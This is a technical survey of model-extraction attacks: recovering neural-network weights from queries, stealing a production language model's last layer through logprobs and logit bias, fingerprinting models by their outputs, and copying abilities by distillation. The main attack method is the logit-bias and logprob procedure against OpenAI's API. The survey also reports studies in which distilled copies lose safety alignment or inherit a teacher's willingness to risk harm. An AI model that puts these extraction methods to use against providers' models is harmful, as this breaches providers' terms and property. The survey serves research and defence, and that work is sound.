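In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced the exhaustive search for signs with methods whose running time grows polynomially, as a fixed power of the network's size, instead of doubling with every unit. The best known is the neuron wiggle. At a fold point, the attacker nudges the input in the direction that changes the unit's total most. The change reaches the output if the unit is on; otherwise, the ReLU blocks it. Other units also react to the nudge, so the attacker repeats the test at many fold points and takes the majority result.

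Canales-Martínez and colleagues reported success on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units each and 1.2 million parameters in all. However, *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) points out that those experiments assumed the attacker already had every signature. Foerster and colleagues ran the two steps together in 2024 on a network with eight hidden layers of 16 units each, and after more than 36 hours they had not recovered the fourth layer.

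In work presented at the cryptography conference Eurocrypt 2026, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues found two reasons why signature recovery fails in deep networks. One is that many fold points give too few equations to determine the weights. Suppose that near some fold point two units are on in the first layer and three in the second. Every change the attacker makes to the second layer passes through the outputs of the two first-layer units, which gives only two independent equations for three unknown weights. In the fourth layer of a small digit classifier, only about 6% of the fold points gave enough equations, and the older attack calculated wrong signatures from the rest. The new attack keeps the whole set of weights that fit each fold point and looks for weights that fit two points at once, which makes at least 90% of the points usable.

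The other reason is that folds from deeper layers get mixed in with those of the layer under attack. Signatures from two points on deeper folds can agree if the same units in the layers between are on at both points, contrary to the 2020 paper's argument that inconsistent signatures would reveal deeper folds. To catch these cases, the new attack calculates where a fold should cross the folds it has already recovered, and queries the victim there. If the fold is not there, it must have bent at a unit the attacker has not recovered yet, so it comes from a deeper layer.

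They also combined the neuron wiggle with a second method from 2024, which solves for all the signs of a layer together. On the network with eight layers of 256 units, the wiggle alone got 15 signs wrong and the combination got none wrong, though this test again assumed that all earlier weights were correct.

With these changes, Liu and colleagues recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of eight units, trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. This was the first attack to get from queries to a finished copy in polynomial time. The copy's relative error was at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space. On much of the remaining 27%, the output seems to depend on weights the attack missed, since the error rises sharply at about the 73% mark.

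Wider networks make only some parts of weight recovery harder. In a test on the fourth layer of a network with 256 units per layer, only three of the 189 groups of matching fold points came from other layers. But comparing fold points in pairs becomes very slow at that width.

### When the victim returns only a label

All these attacks need the raw numbers from the network's last layer, which few services return. When a service returns only hard labels, the attacker cannot measure a slope and can only locate the decision boundary. This boundary is straight within a flat piece of the network and usually bends where it crosses a fold.

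Suppose a classifier returns A if f from the earlier example is greater than x₂, and B otherwise. The boundary is the line x₂ = 1 where the unit is off and x₂ = 2x₁ − 1/3 where it is on. The two lines meet at (2/3, 1), which is on the fold. One point on the fold does not determine its direction. But if the classifier has a third class, and another boundary bends on the same fold at (1, 2), the line through both points is 3x₁ − x₂ = 1. This gives the weights (3, −1) and the bias −1, up to a common factor.

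With d inputs instead of two, a fold has d − 1 dimensions and the bend in the boundary has d − 2. Each bend therefore determines all but one dimension of the fold, and another bend on the same fold normally determines the last one. The places where the boundary bends are called dual points or intersection points.

To find a bend in the decision boundary, the attacker takes two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halves the distance between them until they are close to the boundary. The attacker then follows the boundary in a straight line until the boundary turns away from that line. Next, the attacker measures the boundary's angle on both sides of the bend, which takes a separate search in every input direction.

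Yi Chen and colleagues published the first such attack in 2024, but the computation it required grew exponentially. Carlini and colleagues presented a polynomial-time method at Eurocrypt 2025. To find a unit's sign, they start at a bend in the decision boundary and follow the boundary in both directions. On the side where the unit is active, changes in its output reach later layers, so a unit in those layers should switch sooner than on the other side and bend the boundary again. This holds only on average, so they decide each sign by a vote over 100 to 1,000 bends.

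#### Units that almost never switch off

Whether the cost is polynomial depends on finding bends for every unit. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) argued in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that this becomes unrealistic as networks get deeper. They trained 20-layer networks on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, fed them random inputs, and recorded how often each unit was on. The lowest switching probability in a layer fell exponentially with depth. The number of bends the 2025 method found for a unit was roughly proportional to how often the unit switched. If a unit is off for one input in a billion, the attacker needs about a billion queries to see it off once.

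An attacker can safely miss a unit that is always off, because it contributes nothing to the output. But if the attacker misses a unit that is always on, they get the next layer's weights wrong, because the unit still passes its value to that layer. Ito and colleagues showed that this error remains even with perfect arithmetic, so a single missed unit can make the rest of the attack fail.

They also proposed a remedy, cross-layer extraction. A unit that almost never switches off acts as if it had no ReLU and only multiplies and adds. Its weights therefore merge with those of the next layer, and the attacker can recover the combined effect from the next layer's folds. The resulting copy gives the right answers unless an input switches one of these units off, which is extremely rare. The objection therefore applies more strongly to recovering every individual weight than to building a working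 copy. The evidence for exponential growth also comes from experiments on plain networks tested with random noise, so it does not prove that every deep network behaves this way.

### The first complete hard-label attack

The 2025 attack had never been run on a trained network using labels alone. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) point out that Carlini and colleagues used the victim's own weights to calculate the boundary's angles and detect its bends. Carlini and colleagues later demonstrated the attack using only labels, but on an artificial network whose specially arranged weights made the signs easy to find.

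The new attack determines the units' signs without further queries. It compares a unit's signature with the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary on each side of a bend. On the side where the unit is active, its weights help set the boundary's angle, so the match between the two directions varies more from bend to bend. In a digit classifier with layers of 128 units, this method got 506 of 510 signs right, while walking along the boundary got 337. Both methods used perfect signatures and the same 50 bends per unit.

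For the complete attack, Ito and colleagues used smaller networks, with 16 units in each hidden layer:

| Training data | Hidden layers | Hidden units recovered | Queries | Same label as the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4 | 64 of 64 | 5.3 billion | 98.48% |
| Handwritten digits | 6 | 93 of 96 | 106 billion | 99.95% |
| Clothing | 4 | 64 of 64 | 5.3 billion | 100.00% |
| Clothing | 6 | 95 of 96 | 106 billion | 99.74% |

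The four missing units were on for at most 1% of random inputs. Collecting bends took nearly all the queries, about 265,000 per bend.

The percentages in the last column come from 100,000 inputs of random noise. Agreement might be lower on images of real digits for the networks with missing units, because a unit that is almost always off for noise could be on more often for digits.

#### Why matching labels are not enough

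A high score of this kind does not prove that an attacker has found the weights. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) note in *Extraction meets Distillation* that multiplying all the last layer's weights and biases by the same positive number changes no label, and neither does adding the same amount to every class's score. Networks with different weights can also agree on every input in a finite test set. In the paper's experiments, the attack recovered signs less accurately when it could not read the victim's weights during the boundary walk, but the finished copy still agreed closely with the victim.

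Their code, which builds on the 2025 attack's code, reads the victim's gradients, hidden-layer values and true weights at various stages, and they list every such use. One of these shortcuts detects the boundary by reading the gap between the two highest logits. When they removed it, the number of signatures the code recovered from a small network fell from 142 of 256 to 24.

Ito and colleagues compared the recovered weights directly with the true ones, so their claim to have recovered the hidden layers does not depend on the agreement scores. After they scaled each hidden unit's weights to length 1, the two versions were never more than 0.00001 apart.

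### Faster grouping and unknown architectures

The 2025 method tests every pair of bends with a slow matrix calculation to see whether they lie on the same fold. Carlini and colleagues skipped this step in their own experiments because it would have taken weeks. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method, which calculates an approximate signature from each bend on its own. Two bends on the same fold give nearly parallel signatures, which a simple multiplication can check. Grouping 2,000 bends this way took about one minute, compared with 847 hours for the older method.

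On a digit classifier with layers of 64 units, the attack used only labels to recover the signatures of the first two layers and 26 of the 64 in the third. The test on a larger network, with layers of 256 units, used the victim's gradients to find the bends. The speed-up does not reduce the number of queries, which was 1.8 billion for the second layer of the smaller network.

Chen and colleagues also made the first hard-label attack on convolutional networks with max pooling. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image, and max pooling keeps only the highest result in each neighbourhood. Because the layer uses the same kernel everywhere, bends from different parts of the image all help recover the same few weights. The attack recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small digit-reading network from the 1990s, in under 13 hours with 2.1 billion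 queries.

Earlier attacks on convolutional networks all assumed that the attacker knew the architecture. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can infer it from the signatures. A unit with a 5 × 5 kernel has non-zero weights only in a 5 × 5 patch of its input, so the patch shows the kernel's size, and the distance between neighbouring patches shows how far the kernel moves at each step. Repeated values show how many different kernels the layer has. The attacker can also recognise pooling, because it creates folds where two positions tie for the highest result, and the signature at those folds is the difference between two shifted copies of the kernel.

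The method works with raw outputs and with hard labels. It recovered the architecture of every tested network exactly, with only a few extra queries. Earlier papers had shown how to find the layer sizes of fully connected networks, so keeping an architecture secret no longer gives much protection against these attacks.

### How far this is from a commercial model

The other assumptions are harder to remove. The attacker must be able to send any list of numbers as an input, including ones that look nothing like a photo. The attack also needs inputs that differ by tiny amounts and a victim model that calculates with high precision, usually 64-bit arithmetic. An ordinary image file stores each pixel's colours as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which rules out such small steps. Many commercial models run at 16-bit precision or lower to save money.

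Query budgets are an even bigger obstacle for hard-label attacks. At $1 per thousand queries, copying the networks with six layers of 16 units would cost about $106 million each, and at a thousand queries per second it would take more than three years. Anyone can train a digit classifier as good as these networks from free data within minutes. The networks are also small, with about 14,000 parameters, while ResNet-18, a small image classifier by today's standards, has about 11 million.

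The type of unit matters too. The 2020 attack would fail on a network whose units switch on smoothly, because such a network has no folds. Later papers have extended the approach to some other types of unit. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative totals by a small number instead of replacing them with zero, still produces folds and may help the attacker, because a unit with a negative total still passes on a signal. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest artificial network, Biswas and colleagues recovered 51 to 57 units with leaky ReLU and none with ordinary ReLU. But their code decided which leaky ReLU signatures to accept by comparing them with the true weights, which a real attacker could not do.

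None of these attacks comes close to recovering a whole large language model, but an attacker can use ordinary linear algebra to recover the model's last layer if the API returns enough numerical detail.

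## Recovering a language model's last layer through its API

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the layers before the last turn the text so far into a list of h numbers, called the hidden vector. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W, which has one row of h weights for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

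The vocabulary is much larger than h. Meta's first LLaMA models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and the smallest of them has an h of 4,096. At most 4,096 of its 32,000 logits are therefore independent, and the rest can be computed from those. This means that all the model's logit vectors lie in one h-dimensional subspace, just as all the points on a tabletop lie in one plane. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this fact in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) to extract the last layer of two OpenAI models for a few dollars each. Their attack starts at the output and works whatever the earlier layers look like, unlike attacks that recover whole small networks, which start at the input and need ReLU units.

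### A model with five tokens

This table shows an invented model with h = 2 and five tokens. An attacker who could read its logits would see the last three columns, but not the rows of W.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| fox | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| the | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| ran | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 | −4 |

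The attacker also can't see the hidden vectors for the three prompts, which are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1). But the third column of logits equals the second minus the first, and the logits for any further prompt will also be a weighted sum of the first two columns. Only two columns are independent, so h is 2.

Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact mix of the others. The attacker therefore uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the independent directions in which the columns vary and measures the variation along each with a singular value. For this table the singular values are 9.37, 5.84 and 0, but rounding errors would make the last one tiny instead of zero. The attacker collects logits for more than h prompts and looks for where the singular values suddenly drop.

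Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models whose h is public. Their estimate was off by at most one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 instead of 768, because at normal precision the model's hidden vectors vary in only 757 directions.

The same table also gives away W, up to a change of coordinates. The first two columns give "cat" the row (1, 3), "dog" (2, 1) and "fox" (3, 4). These are not the true rows, but the relations between tokens are right: "fox" is "cat" plus "dog" in both versions. In symbols,

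stolen matrix = W · G

where G is an unknown h-by-h matrix, here with the rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). SVD produces a stolen matrix of this kind from all the prompts at once, which makes it more precise. Queries cannot pin down W completely, because the owner could rotate its rows, adjust the earlier layers to match, and have a model that gives exactly the same answers.

### Rebuilding the logits from a few probabilities

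No production API returned full logits. OpenAI's API returned logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities, for the five most probable tokens. It also let customers add a bias of −100 to 100 to the logits of up to 300 chosen tokens, for example to ban a word. An attacker could use the bias to push any token into the top five.

A token's logprob is its logit minus the logarithm of softmax's total. A bias changes that total, but the change is the same for every token, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one logprob from another. Let R be the token that ranks first without any bias, and add a bias B to token i. The difference between their logits is then

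z_i − z_R = logprob_i − logprob_R − B

For prompt 2 in the example, R is "the". Suppose the API returns the top two logprobs and the attacker adds a bias of 10 to "dog". The API then returns −0.004 for "dog" and −6.004 for "the". The difference between their logits without the bias is therefore −0.004 + 6.004 − 10 = −4, which matches the true logits of 1 for "dog" and 5 for "the". The attacker never learns z_R itself, but can shift each prompt's logits so that they average zero.

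With five logprobs per answer, each query reveals four logits, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding only the hidden dimension h takes far fewer queries, because the attacker needs the logits of only slightly more than h tokens. Carlini and colleagues also saved queries by using the logit bias to make the model repeat one token, which exposed logprobs at several positions in a single answer.

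Hiding the logprobs does not stop the attack as long as the bias option remains. John Morris and colleagues had already shown in *Language Model Inversion* (2023) that the smallest bias that makes a token the model's top choice equals the gap between its logit and the highest logit. An attacker can find this bias by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Carlini and colleagues' best version of the attack without logprobs needed 3.7 queries per logit, about fifteen times as many as with logprobs.

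### What the attack found in OpenAI's models

OpenAI gave permission for tests on five models and confirmed that every value of h was correct.

| Model | h | Cost of finding h | Cost of extracting W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

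The researchers extracted W only for ada and babbage, to protect the weights of the other three models. After they aligned the stolen and true matrices using the best-fitting G, the typical error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. Based on their tests on open models, random weights would be off by about 0.02.

OpenAI asked them not to publish h for the GPT-3.5 models, but Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had found the same weakness independently and published an estimate in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities from a slightly later version of gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They guessed that the true h was 4,096, since h is usually a power of two and about 500 corrupted answers would explain the excess. This estimate is less certain than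 the confirmed figures, because the h of babbage-002 is not a power of two and a value such as 4,608 would fit the measurement without any corrupted answers.

### Fixes, and what providers did

Carlini and colleagues proposed several defences, each with a drawback. Removing the bias option is the simplest, but customers use it to control what a model writes. A provider could instead replace it with a list of banned tokens. Refusing requests that combine a bias with logprobs would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Adding enough noise to the logits would work, but may make the model less useful. Limiting biased queries per prompt would require tracking customers' queries, and an attacker may be able to spread them over many accounts.

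Other proposals change the model. An owner could replace the last layer with two layers and a non-linear step between them, so that the logits no longer lie in a small subspace. This works only if the first layer's output is wider than the vocabulary, which for 100,000 tokens means more than 10 billion extra weights. A smaller change is to add fake dimensions to W and feed them random noise. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small look as if its h were 1,024, which hides the model's true width but does not stop the leak.

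The researchers told the affected companies in December 2023. According to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google restricted the combined use of bias and logprobs in its API after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic had never offered a bias option, so its API was not vulnerable. Customers noticed OpenAI's change before they knew the reason. One reported in a forum thread, *Logit_bias does not work now*, that the bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the logprobs.

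By 2026, the newest models revealed even less. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page still listed both options in May, with a warning that support differs between models. A developer reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that those two models returned logprobs only with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. Customers can't switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists levels from "low" to "max". EvoLink, a vendor of AI services, lists logprobs among the options that GPT-6 Astra rejects. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual commercial API as returning the logprob of each chosen token and accepting no bias.

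#### What still leaks

An attacker can roughly estimate h even from that one logprob. Ellis and colleagues' attack, NightVision, uses prompts that almost any token might follow, such as mixtures of emoji and Braille. It samples each prompt up to a million times, until more than h different tokens have each appeared after every prompt in a large set. The attacker then puts these tokens' logprobs in a table and examines its spectrum much as before. On 32 open models, the estimate of h was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. The attack also took 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack, typically about 400 billion, which would cost $400,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens.

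*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) showed that an attacker can recover exact logits through an API that accepts a bias but returns only text. Earlier attacks could not determine the constant common to all the logits, because changing it leaves the probabilities the same. For example, logits of 30 and 28 give the same probabilities as logits of 29.875 and 27.875, and with exact arithmetic no bias would make the two pairs produce different outputs. But 32-bit floating-point numbers are spaced twice as far apart just above 32 as just below it. A suitable bias raises both pairs to around 32, where rounding makes a different token win in each case. Determining a logit exactly takes at most 52 queries.

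Chen and Gong used this to extract the whole last layer of a small model with a vocabulary of 512 tokens and an h of 64, again up to an unknown G. The attack requires stable 32-bit arithmetic and a model that always picks the top token. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 compute their logits in a 16-bit format, so the attack may not carry over directly to them. A provider can also block the attack by subtracting the highest logit from all the others before adding the bias. The recovered constant does not affect the model's probabilities, so it is of little use to someone who wants to copy the model's behaviour.

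### Recognising a model by its outputs

The subspace also identifies the model. In the five-token example, the logit of "fox" always equals that of "cat" plus that of "dog", so logits that break this rule must come from another model. Finlayson and colleagues tested this in 2024 on Pythia-70M, a small open model. Its logits fitted only the subspace of the version that produced them, not those of the versions saved just before and after it in training. Customers could use this test to detect an unannounced update, or to catch a company selling an open model as its own. That company could escape detection by training the model slightly further.

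Anyone who has extracted the subspace can also forge logits that fit it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) therefore uses a stricter constraint. Nearly all language models rescale the hidden vector to a standard length before the last layer, which places it on a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid inside the subspace, and all the model's logits lie on the ellipsoid's surface. In tests on four open models, outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipsoid of the model that produced them than to the others.

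To forge such outputs by the known methods, an attacker must work out the ellipsoid, which takes about h²/2 full sets of logprobs instead of h. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the data would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. The time to fit the ellipsoid grows with the sixth power of h, and a rough extrapolation gives thousands of years for a model with 70 billion parameters. However, checking an output requires logprobs, which few providers still return.

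Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, found that the order in which a model ranks tokens is enough to identify it. A random W with seven tokens and an h of 3 can produce only 352 of the 5,040 possible orders, and the share shrinks rapidly as models grow. After one more training step, Pythia-70M could not produce any of the 100 full rankings they tested. They also proved that finding another W that can produce a given set of rankings is NP-hard.

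But full rankings also leak an approximate W, because tokens with similar rows tend to rise and fall in the ranking together. Finlayson and colleagues suggest showing only the top part of the ranking. For Pythia-70M, somewhere between the top 370 and the top 16,000 tokens was enough to identify the model without revealing a useful copy of W. The leak from rankings also weakens one of the 2024 defences, because if customers can ban tokens, an attacker can recover the ranking by repeatedly banning the top token.

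### What the last layer is worth

The last layer is a small part of a large model. In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, W has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, about 262 million, or 0.4% of the total. The attack does not extend to the earlier layers because they are not linear. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning W, and presented their result mainly as proof that an outsider can extract exact information from a commercial model.

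A competitor does learn h, which gives a rough idea of the model's size. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that h was 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo and inferred that the model used about 7 billion parameters per token, since most known models of that width have about that many. This is only a rough guide to total size, because a model may also have many parameters that it does not use for every token.

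The subspace is more useful for other attacks. An attacker who knows it can compute all the logits from h of them, so getting a full set of probabilities from an API like that of gpt-3.5-turbo takes about 800 queries instead of 20,000. Those probabilities are the soft labels that help in training a copy. They also contain information about the prompt. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), Murtaza Nazir and colleagues used h logprobs per token to reconstruct hidden prompts.

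Recent theory suggests that logits could reveal far more than one layer. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) examines a much larger table, with a row for each opening text and columns for the logits after many possible continuations, and finds that it also has only a few important directions. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) proves that an algorithm can efficiently learn the behaviour of any model with this property from its logits. The proof guarantees that the learned model writes similar text, but not that it has the same weights. The algorithm also needs access to logits, which providers have been removing from their APIs.

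## Copying a language model's abilities from its text

A provider can stop returning logits, but it has to return text, because its customers pay for text. Anyone who collects enough of that text can train another model on it. This is called distillation, and AI companies routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. Distillation becomes an attack when the owner of the victim model forbids it. Papers on distillation call the victim the "teacher" and the copy the "student".

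The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose prompts that call for the skill in question, such as maths problems or programming tasks.
2. Send them to the victim model and store its answers, along with the reasoning trace (the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer) if the interface shows it.
3. Filter out answers that are wrong, garbled or too easy to be useful.
4. Fine-tune another model on the rest. This model has already learned to read and write, so the new examples only have to adjust it.

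In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) described all four steps in detail. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model answer each one and show its reasoning. About 7,400 of these were failed requests or badly formatted examples. The researchers took 384 questions directly from datasets they trusted. From the rest, they removed every question that either of two open models could answer, then picked from many fields, favouring long reasoning traces. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the resulting 1,000 examples. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

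### Why the copy doesn't match the victim's probabilities

Fine-tuning on text applies the hard-label loss to one token after another. If the victim's answer consists of the tokens t₁, t₂, …, t_n, the loss is

L = −[log q(t₁) + log q(t₂ | t₁) + … + log q(t_n | t₁ … t_n₋₁)]

where q is the probability the copy gives to each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose that at some point the victim model gives "so" a probability of 0.6, "therefore" 0.3 and "thus" 0.1. The attacker sees only the word it picked. Thousands of samples from the same point would reveal the probabilities, and the average loss would then equal the soft-label loss. But two answers to the same prompt usually diverge after a few words, so the attacker sees most positions only once.

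Filtering the victim's outputs makes the copy behave less like the victim. If the victim solves a problem in three attempts out of ten and the attacker keeps only those three, the copy trains only on correct answers. This difference doesn't matter to someone who wants a working product, because many different texts can solve the same problem. Studies of distillation therefore measure the copy's accuracy on tasks and rarely its fidelity to the victim.

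The victim model can also help as a grader, without supplying any text to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the attacker's model writes several answers to one question, a grader scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes how it trained its reasoning model R1, gives each answer this weight:

A = (score − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

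If the victim model scores four answers 3, 5, 5 and 7, their weights are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so training makes the first answer less likely and the last more likely. A simple program can grade a maths answer by comparing it with the known solution, but an essay or a legal memo needs a judge, and using a strong model costs less than hiring human experts.

### Style, skills and facts

Evidence from 2023 suggested that copies learned to sound like the victim without becoming as capable. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the copy did so 81% of the time, up from 13% before fine-tuning. But on tests of knowledge, coding and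 problem solving, the copies were no better than the models they started from.

Narrower imitation worked better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 factual questions with answers, modelled on ten examples from a benchmark called Natural Questions. These are the percentages of benchmark questions that two versions of Meta's LLaMA then answered correctly:

| Training examples | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
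|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions like those in the benchmark | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly trains it to use knowledge it already contains. They advised developers to build better base models instead of imitating ChatGPT.

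Reasoning traces changed the picture in 2025. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1 to fine-tune a family of smaller open models, and Muennighoff and colleagues compared the largest Qwen version with their own copy of Gemini. Their table of results includes AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition with 30 problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. The scores are in per cent:

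| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before distillation | none | 26.7 | 49.0 |
| s1, copy of Gemini | 1,000 | 50.0 | 56.6 |
| s1, made to reason for longer | 1,000 | 56.7 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | | 60.0 | not tested |
| R1 | | 79.8 | 71.5 |

The researchers made s1 reason for longer by stopping it from ending its trace and adding the word "Wait", after which it often found its own mistakes. With this change, it solved 17 of the 30 problems, one fewer than Gemini.

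These results fit the 2023 explanation better than they first appear to. A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics, and a grading model marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 Gemini answers correct. Qwen2.5-32B had probably learned most of the mathematics before this training and picked up from the traces how to work through a problem and check the result. The 2023 copies started from much weaker models and were trained on chat, which rarely includes such working. The choice of examples also mattered. Training on 1,000 picked at random gave much worse results, while training on all 59,000 worked hardly any better than training on the selected 1,000.

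*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) describes a controlled experiment that tested separately whether a student model learns new facts and new skills from its teacher. The researchers taught a small model some facts and how to link them in simple chains. They then made several teachers from it, including one that learned additional facts and another that learned to combine the original facts in branching structures. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores them. Students trained this way picked up new skills but not new facts. A rival with only the victim's text may get different results, because the method normally needs the teacher's token probabilities and these teachers were built from the same model as the student.

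Distillation can also beat reinforcement learning for small models. According to *Scale or Reason?* (2025), DeepSeek's distilled model averaged 71.55 across benchmarks, compared with 58.45 for one DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. Mistral found a much smaller advantage in a similar comparison, 60.71 to 58.91. Both companies distilled their own models, with full access to the traces.

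Outsiders often can't see a model's full reasoning, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hide it or replace it with short summaries. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained student models on such summaries from commercial models and found that the students still gained some ability. They also describe trace inversion, a method in which an attacker trains a separate model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from the summaries and answers.

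By late 2026, researchers were using text from closed models to teach longer tasks, in which a model acts as an agent over many steps. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model asks a stronger model for advice during training and later works without it. The student succeeded on 59.8% of test tasks. When the researchers kept the advice but removed the distillation step, success fell to 47.5%. When they removed the adviser and let the student learn from its own successful attempts, it reached 52.1%, so the adviser added 7.7 points.

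### Whether safety training carries over

A copy trained on ordinary answers may lose safety behaviour that its base model had. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, collected 25,000 harmless medical answers from Meditron-7B, an open medical model, and used them to fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model. The attack cost about $12. The copy gave unsafe answers to 86% of adversarial prompts, compared with 66% for Meditron and 46% for LLaMA 3 before the fine-tuning. The main test set had only 50 prompts. Meditron was itself a poor model of safety, but that alone does not easily explain why the copy was less safe than the original LLaMA 3.

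Other experiments also found that distillation can make a student less safe. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families more likely to comply with harmful requests. The student in *DART* (2026) learned its teacher's reasoning but not the unstated limits that kept the teacher's answers safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), researchers trained students on about 28,000 refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini, but the students became easier to trick into giving harmful answers. The researchers suspect that the many refusals of borderline requests caused this, because earlier work had linked such examples to weaker safety.

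Gudibande and colleagues had found the opposite in 2023, when their copies became less toxic as they trained on more ChatGPT conversations. The copies started from LLaMA models with no safety training, so ChatGPT's cautious replies could only make them safer. Later students often started from models that already refused harmful requests, so training could make them less safe.

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) found that student models took on their teacher's willingness to risk harming people, although the text they learned from had nothing to do with safety. The teachers were two versions of a Qwen model, one trained to be more willing than the other to take such risks to reach a goal. Both answered the same science and maths questions, and the students were trained only on answers to questions that both teachers got right. One student avoided the harmful option in 59% of test scenarios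 after learning from the more cautious teacher, and in 31% after learning from the other.

The students picked up the tendency partly from about 2% of the tokens, mostly ordinary words at points where the two teachers would have continued differently. When Tang and Yen left these tokens out of training, the gap between the two students shrank from 28 to 20 points, and with another student model from 23 to 10. The teacher's tendency had no consistent effect on refusals of openly harmful requests, and teachers built on a Mistral model passed on their tendency less reliably. Fine-tuning the students on safety examples afterwards made them less cautious. Preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, made them more cautious, but students of the risk-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than students of the original model.

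A company that distils a rival's model can therefore lose safeguards without meaning to, but it can add its own afterwards. DeepSeek used 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe to train a second model to score the safety of answers. Such scores then served as rewards in R1's final round of reinforcement learning.

### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying abilities from its model Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three used Claude in breach of its terms, often through resellers that hid the real customer's identity.

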